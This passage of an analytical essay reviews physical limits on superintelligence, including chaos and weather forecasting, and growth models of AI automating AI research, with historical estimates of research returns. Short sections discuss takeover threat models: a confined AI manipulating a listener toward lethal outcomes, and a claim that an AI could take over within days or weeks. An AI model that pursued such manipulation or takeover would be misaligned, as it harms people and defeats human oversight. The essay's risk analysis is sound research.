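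The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If an operation in training counts the same as one in the brain, software would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain had to evolve to fit inside a body. They added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for this, which gives a range of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

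Taken literally, the midpoint means somebody could train the equivalent of GPT-6 with 10^16 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would finish in ten seconds. At the low end of the range it would take a little over a day, and at the high end a thousandth of a second. No known law of physics forbids this, but nobody has shown that such efficient learning methods exist, and the high end is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

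These estimates also measure computing power rather than intelligence. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. If each doubling brings only a fixed gain in performance, as in several of Thorstad's examples, 43 doublings might transform one field and make little difference in another. If computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the recent rate estimated by Genewein and colleagues, it would grow by 24 orders of magnitude in 24 years. Known physics therefore seems to allow many more years of rapid growth in computing, but we cannot tell from physics how much ability that growth would add.

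### Chaos

More computing power may not help an agent predict the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could calculate everything that would follow. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts argue that chaos makes such prediction impossible for any real agent. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. No instrument is perfectly precise, so every forecast of a chaotic system eventually fails.

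Their main example is pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle and leaves in a slightly different direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error is at least five times as large. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows after 12 bounces to

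5^12 × 10^−10 metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres

which is enough to make the ball miss a disk it should have hit in the centre.

Heninger attributes the atomic limit on precision partly to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams, the principle allows a precision roughly ten million times finer than an atom. A better reason for the limit is that the surfaces of the ball and disks are made of atoms that constantly jiggle with heat. The mistake makes little difference to his argument, because even ten million times more precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

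In this example, skill rises slowly with precision. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A machine with atomic precision, which is a million times finer, can predict fewer than 12.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather forecasts face the same problem. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. If forecasters measure today's weather 1,000 times more precisely, the forecast stays useful for about 20 more days, because the errors grow back to their previous size after about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

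In this kind of chaos, better measurements always allow forecasts further ahead, though the precision required rises rapidly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger claim in 1969, that the atmosphere has a fixed forecast horizon which no improvement in measurement can extend. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in the smallest eddies soon spread to larger ones. Removing errors at smaller and smaller scales therefore adds less and less time to the forecast. In the kind of turbulence behind this argument, each halving of the smallest scale measured adds about 63% as much time as the halving before. If the first halving added five days (an invented figure), the next would add about three and the one after that about two, and the total gain would never exceed about 13.5 days.

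*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, though people often credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More realistic models changed the estimate only modestly. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that reducing current measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

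Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to produce forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each forecast, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to match the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts that they optimised over 32 days, some skill lasted for 33 days and practically useful skill lasted for 27.5 days.

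The method can't produce a real forecast because it requires knowing the weather in advance. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the atmosphere for about a month, which should be impossible if the limit on prediction is two weeks. However, the adjustments may partly compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the weather data. When they gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%.

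Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this concern. They got similar gains by adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions unchanged. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only when these improved both models' forecasts, which narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. This suggests that some of the corrections fix real errors in the starting conditions.

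GraphCast also divides the world into a grid with cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it does not represent the small eddies on which Lorenz's argument depends. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in those eddies may have little effect on large weather systems, but a model that leaves out the eddies can't show whether they are right. The two-week limit is now in doubt, though nobody has shown how to make skilful forecasts beyond it in real time.

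How far a superintelligence could surpass existing weather forecasts depends on how far ahead the weather can be predicted at all. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Even a perfect forecaster could add only about four days to that if the limit is two weeks, or about 20 days if the limit is 30.

### Controlling what you cannot predict

An agent may be able to get what it wants without forecasting far ahead. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and return it safely. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post made the same point about weather, which people deal with largely by preparing for whatever comes.

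Frequent corrections also make control much easier than prediction. If errors double every two days, an agent that corrects the system every day has to undo only about 41% growth each time, however long the task lasts. But it must be able to keep observing the system well and influencing it strongly enough. Another commenter noted that a chaotic system stops following the plan once the agent loses contact with it, and that other agents who react quickly can cancel out the first agent's influence.

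Chaos therefore weakens some stories about superintelligence more than others. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page marked as under review, considers a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain. It also argues that a superintelligence could not perfect its manipulation of someone by simulating them, because parts of the brain are chaotic over less than a second. But people already manipulate one another without simulations, so this does not protect against ordinary persuasion.

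Limits on prediction would also still allow an AI to far exceed human ability. One commenter imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people working together, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It still could not forecast the weather a year ahead, but it could outperform humanity at many other things.

Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion from research on human expertise. He was responding to machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence and others, who argued that extra intelligence must eventually be of little use because forecasts become unreliable so quickly. In a 2016 preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala concluded that limits on forecasting hardly restrict how capable AI could become in practice. In the abstract of his revised manuscript for the journal *Physica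 Scripta*, which published the paper in 2017, he made the milder claim that AI could still "substantially improve on human intelligence".

Sotala mainly argues that limits can exist without people being close to them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and slow nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the same point. He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to include only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables. Fields can also become more predictable as forecasters improve, as weather forecasting did when meteorology replaced guesswork.

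These are good reasons to doubt that people predict as well as is possible, but they do not show how much better prediction could get. A simulation with 10,000 variables may be no more accurate than one with three if nobody can measure the other 9,997. Forecasting contests can test this more directly. Sotala is more convincing when he argues that an expert doesn't need a complete plan. A chess master does not work out the whole game at the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each position.

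### Experiments and construction take time

Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies and societies run at the speed of the real world unless somebody can simulate them accurately enough. A million artificial researchers can run more medical trials at once, but they cannot find out any sooner whether patients survive for five years.

A more capable researcher could need fewer experiments. Suppose a project requires ten one-month experiments, one after another, with five months of thinking before each, for a total of 60 months. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes ten months. If better thinking also makes seven of the experiments unnecessary, it takes three. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the time experiments take today doesn't set a fixed minimum for such a researcher.

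Sotala argues that an AI could learn a great deal without new experiments. It could study recorded games, scientific papers and the vast amount of social interaction online, and it could practise mathematics and programming on its own. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments. He concludes that an AI could plausibly take over within days or weeks. He bases this mainly on finding no practical minimum for the time needed, which does not show that such speed is likely.

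Construction is slow too. Most of the room for growth that Davidson and colleagues find in chip production depends on building enormous numbers of solar panels and chip factories. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could first raise output by directing human workers, until they were working as efficiently as people can. Further growth would then depend on robots. How long this would take depends more on engineering than on fundamental physics. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so physics allows complicated things to be built very quickly, although a bacterium is much simpler to build than an industrial economy. How long each round of building and testing takes also affects whether AI progress can accelerate.

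### DeepMind's six limits

Genewein and colleagues group the limits on superintelligence under six headings. The last column below adds examples of what each one leaves open.

| Limit | What it restricts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fundamental physics** | The speed, energy use and memory of computers | Chips many thousands of times more efficient than today's |
| **Real time** | Experiments on things that nobody can simulate accurately | Better choice of experiments, and many at once |
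| **Physical manipulation** | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and others cost time and energy | Much faster construction than in today's factories |
| **Ignorance, observability and controllability** | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control | Steering a system with frequent corrections |
| **Complexity theory** | Some problems take too long to solve in the worst case | Good approximate solutions |
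| **Logic** | No program can answer every question | Answers in many particular cases |

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits rarely determine whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Proving that a cure for ageing is physically impossible would require showing that every possible treatment needs more energy, precision or computation than the limits allow, while showing that a cure is possible would require knowing far more about how bodies age.

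## Growth models of AI improving AI

Physical limits constrain how far AI could progress but don't determine how fast. To study the speed, researchers have used growth models that economists developed to explain how research raises productivity. In these models, whether the feedback premise holds depends on a few numbers.

### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

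dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

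Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by saying that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

With AI, better technology can supply the researchers directly. Suppose AI does all the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides, and let C be the computing power available for research. Then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

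dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, in models where AI speeds up chip improvement.

If C is fixed, progress accelerates exactly when the exponent 1 + λ − β is greater than 1, or equivalently when λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is called the returns ratio, r. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, because the growth rate in Jones's equation stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast.

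If r is above 1, doubling research labour eventually more than doubles efficiency. That gain then more than doubles the labour again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less labour than the next round needs, and progress slows.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas most other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Below, r is the ratio and p is the exponent.

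Modellers can estimate r from past growth rates, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, r is probably above 1. However, from steady past growth modellers can estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β, and not the two values separately. For example, r is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, but a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would make progress four times as fast in the first case and only twice as fast in the second. Difficulty in using many researchers at once could therefore delay an explosion even if r is above 1.

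The equation also treats research labour as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubting that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a set of tasks. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient fast enough and also to take over more tasks fast enough.

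### Why small differences matter

A simpler equation, dA/dt = A^p, shows how sensitive these models are to the exponent. Suppose A starts at 1.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

When p is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. When p is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. When p is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur in the first ten units of time.

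At time 1, the three results are too close to distinguish with a rough measurement. By time 10, one is a thousand and another is infinite. Even with an exponent above 1, A can take a long time to become infinite. If p is 1.01, A is only about 38,000 at time 10 and becomes infinite at time 100.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the standard model to AI, starting from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. In the model, a software intelligence explosion follows if r is above 1, so their argument that one could happen depends on their estimate of r from historical data.

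The threshold matters less if AI greatly speeds up research from the start. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds two quantities to the model: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The invented example below shows why both matter. In it, software efficiency doubles every year with human researchers, and automation at first makes progress ten times faster. All three cases use a λ of 0.6 and differ only in β.

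| Returns ratio r | Exponent p | Doublings in the first year | Time to double 10 times | Time to double 43 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.9 | about 8 | 17 months | 26 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 months | 4.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | about 16 | 9 months | 17 months |

Even with r below 1, the first year would bring nearly as much progress as eight years at the human rate. If software could double in efficiency only ten more times, it would reach its limit within a year and a half in all three cases. But if it could double 43 times, the middle of Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's rough range, reaching the limit would take between 17 months and 26 years. The exact value of r therefore matters most if software has a lot of room to improve.

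### More than one loop

AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, either of which would provide more computing power for AI research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements based on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden that was unpublished at the time.

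Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce an explosion can produce one together. Suppose that doubling research labour eventually brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance (both figures are invented). Total AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.2 times. Sustained acceleration requires more than one doubling, which neither loop provides alone.

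*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general model, in which progress or automation in one research sector makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

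World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the economic loop in terms of money. Extra machines ordinarily bring diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them, but AI lets machines replace some of those people. Growth can then become explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, whether the AI makes products or does research.

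In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result shows that growth can explode before the whole economy is automated. The six-year figure is less informative because it depends on the trends continuing and on the equations holding at speeds nobody has observed.

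The loops also differ greatly in speed. Chip production may be the most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is much slower than software, and even software developers have to wait for training runs. In the example above, where r is 1.2, the 43rd doubling takes only two days, which seems impossible if each new system takes three months to train.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

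In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Ord shows that this result comes from choosing an equation in which progress depends on a fixed power of A, and that faster-than-exponential growth need not be singular.

Ord considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. The time needed for a small increase in A is the size of the increase divided by f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these times over every increase from the starting level. If the sum is finite and f stays positive, growth is singular.

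The equation dA/dt = A × log A does not meet this condition. If the logarithm is natural and A starts at about 2.7, A reaches about 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and more than 500 million at time 3. A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every later date. Ord suggests that this pattern could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation partly because it avoids infinity.

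Ord concedes that this possibility is narrow if improvement is continuous, because slightly stronger or weaker returns would change the pattern. It becomes much broader once the model includes the time needed to build each new system.

### Generation time

Each pass through a feedback loop takes time. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own sound from a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross that distance. These steps are so short that engineers can usually treat the process as continuous. AI developers, by contrast, may need months or years to build a successor.

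Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, singular growth is impossible, however much each round achieves. Only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at time 1. If A instead rises by A² once in each unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five rounds. A still grows very fast, but it never becomes infinite.

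Solomonoff's example from 1985 shows how a shrinking generation time could produce singular growth. Suppose that AI does the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

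Infinitely many doublings would therefore happen before the end of year 4.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because somebody still has to make the chips.

| Round | Speed afterwards | Finish without a minimum | Finish with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2 | 4 | year 3 | year 3 |
| 3 | 8 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
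| 5 | 32 | year 3.875 | year 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 3.996 | year 5.25 |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after the fourth round. Computers are 32 times as fast at the end of year 4, 512 times at the end of year 5 and about 8,200 times at the end of year 6. The singularity disappears, but computers still become 16 times faster every year, an increase that would have taken eight years at the original rate.

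Solomonoff's example also leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips. Suppose that each doubling takes 50% more work than the last. Researchers who work twice as fast after each doubling then finish the next one in three-quarters of the time, and all the doublings together take eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which corresponds to r = 1 with no duplication of effort, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential from the start. If each takes more than twice as much work, the doublings take longer and longer.

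### Ord's theorem

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total
- the improvements from all the rounds add up to infinity

Suppose that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each round gets shorter, approaching zero, but the total time has no limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, so growth cannot be singular. But if the second round takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, infinitely many rounds finish within about 20 months. Moravec found the same difference in his models of computers that help design faster computers. Progress does not become singular if each generation's speed is proportional to its number, but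 it does if speed is proportional to the square of that number.

The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and the gains can shrink, as long as they do not shrink too fast. The halving gains in Chalmers's example shrink too fast, because they add up to a finite total.

Growth cannot be singular if generation time shrinks too slowly, however large the improvements are. This is why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. If each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the average doubling time can fall towards zero even though every round still takes three months. A falling doubling time is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of singular growth.

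Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time of AI research close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades to develop, a better way of training a large model months, and a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) only seconds. But an agent that can rewrite only its own scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes. Eth and Davidson had considered systems that make their successors quicker to train, but did not claim that this could continue indefinitely.

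Ord argues convincingly against singular growth, but worries about an intelligence explosion do not depend on it. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Knowing the minimum generation time and the gain per round would be more useful to a government or a safety researcher than knowing whether the equations lead to infinity.

### Where growth would level off

Ord doubts that anyone who uses singular models believes AI ability will become infinite. The equations can describe the rise well for a while and then stop working. He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases.

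While people do all the research, progress is exponential. As AI does more of it, the time needed to build each generation of AI falls towards the minimum that machines can achieve, and growth is faster than exponential. Once that time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate than before. Ability levels off when the possible improvements run out. This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by a constant percentage, which nobody has established.

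Ord adds that progress could level off well below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chip might be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of AI. Developers might lack data on skills that people rarely put into words, or flaws in the first system could hold back all its successors. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

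The standard equation cannot represent such a ceiling. In Jones's model, ideas get steadily harder to find but never run out, so efficiency keeps growing forever, even if more and more slowly. Modellers who want a plateau have to add it and choose its height, as Davidson and Houlden do by setting a distance to the limits of software. A growth model therefore cannot provide evidence for the headroom premise if the amount of headroom is one of its assumptions.

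### What a growth curve can prove

The lack of an agreed scale for intelligence makes an intelligence explosion harder to detect. The same growth can be faster than exponential on one scale but not on another.

Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. If a measure becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too, so both scales give the same answer. But the answer can change if only one of the measures has a maximum, as in Hutter's example of the perfect chess player. Similarly, if a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%.

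Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR sets, however long they were. But it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system could do the same tasks with far less computing power.

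Measured returns are also limited as evidence of a coming singularity, because growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow about 310-fold in the first year and still be finite on every later date. Someone who applied the standard model to the first three months would conclude that a singularity was coming.

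No finite amount of data can show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on the whole future course of returns. Returns could be strong at first and then collapse, or weak at first and then recover. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as some evidence against. But existing measures of AI ability are too noisy to show which side of the threshold returns are on when they are close to it. He suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

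### Conditions and facts

Growth models can show which conditions would be enough for an explosion if their assumptions hold. In the standard model, the conditions are that AI can do all the research, that more copies can substitute for better researchers, and that r is above 1. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, several weaker feedback loops can be enough together. Ord's theorem shows that growth cannot become infinite in any of these cases if each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time. The mathematics is sound in each case, but it cannot establish whether AI research meets any of these conditions.

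*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists work still to do, including estimating whether economic feedback makes acceleration self-sustaining and extending the model to separate sectors for software, hardware and data. It also recommends surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies to get better values for the main parameters.

Another task is to measure the returns to research when growth is not steady. This may be the hardest, because estimates of r come from periods when research effort and technology both grew at fairly constant rates. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce within months, and the returns could then be quite different.

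## Estimates of the feedback from historical data

In the standard growth model, AI that does all the research produces accelerating progress if the returns ratio r is above 1. Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For AI, both rates are uncertain, and estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

### Chips and the rest of the economy

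Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of male graduates. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but only by increasing its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad relies on this figure, as do Genewein and colleagues.

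The figure depends on whose research is counted. If each company's spending is counted only in proportion to its share of patents on semiconductors, the increase is 8-fold. For Intel and its rival AMD alone, it is 352-fold, largely because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

For chips, r was above 1 even though better ones became harder to invent. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so r was roughly 5. Even using the 352-fold increase in research effort, r was about 2.6. Bloom and colleagues point out that research productivity in the chip industry fell so steeply because research effort grew so fast, and that chips show the mildest diminishing returns of the technologies for which they could calculate a steady decline. Their figures imply an r of only about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and about 0.2 for corn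 yields.

The 18-fold increase that some people cite against an intelligence explosion therefore partly supports the case for one. Chip research did not explode despite its high returns because people did most of the work, and denser chips did not increase the number of researchers.

### Returns in software

Software is a more relevant case. Tadepalli collects several estimates of r for it, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

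| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several software fields | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Language models are the most relevant field and have the highest central estimate, but their history is short.

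### How fast do algorithms improve?

The largest disagreement is over algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The table below uses estimates that Tadepalli lists, plus a higher one from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors. The last column divides each growth rate by the same figure for growth in research staff, Tadepalli's estimate of about 2.4-fold a year at leading AI companies.

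| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language model training, only gains that work at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All the methods used to build a model, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

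The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over eleven years. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that was independent of scale.

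This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which computing power stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model. Capability equals the computing power for training, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. They add that real progress might not stop like this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs, and might have looked for different ones if the supply of chips had been fixed.

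Estimates also differ because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in computing power does not explain, so the result can include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Estimates for models released since 2024 are particularly uncertain because companies disclose little about how much computing power they used.

The cost of training a model can also fall at a different rate from the cost of running it, and running costs matter more for the number of artificial researchers a company can afford. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, which is far more than algorithms alone can explain. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for part of the fall. Developers can also spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run. The 3.2-fold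 estimate removes the effect of hardware, but it relies on a small set of models over about a year and a half.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers but leave computing power unchanged. How much this would speed up research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%.

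Suppose a laboratory produces one unit of research effort from one unit of labour and one of computing power, weighted equally. The table shows its research effort when only labour increases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

The fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort only when σ is below 1. At 0.5, the ceiling in this example is 2, so a million extra researchers would be hardly more useful than a hundred.

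Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the standard model. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and an explosion requires r to be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a team of constant size could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

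They estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method was to check how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. They did this in two ways:

- **Raw computing power.** This version treats a unit of computing power as equally useful for research in any year. It gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing power.
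- **Experiments near the frontier.** This version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because computing power became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending from staff to computing power. If raw computing power matters, companies bought more of it after its price fell, as they would if it could replace staff. If large experiments matter, companies spent a growing share of their money on them even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

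The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power each company used for training. If the true fraction was constant, it would matter little that it wasn't a third. If the fraction changed over time, the second version is especially unreliable, because the assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

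Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, yet doing so changed it completely. They describe their results as qualitatively similar under other assumptions. But with a different method of calculating the price of computing power, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which is across the threshold by only about one standard error.

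A σ below 1 would also allow a large, temporary acceleration. At 0.9, the ceiling in the example above is 512 times the original research effort, although the laboratory would need an enormous amount of labour to approach it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

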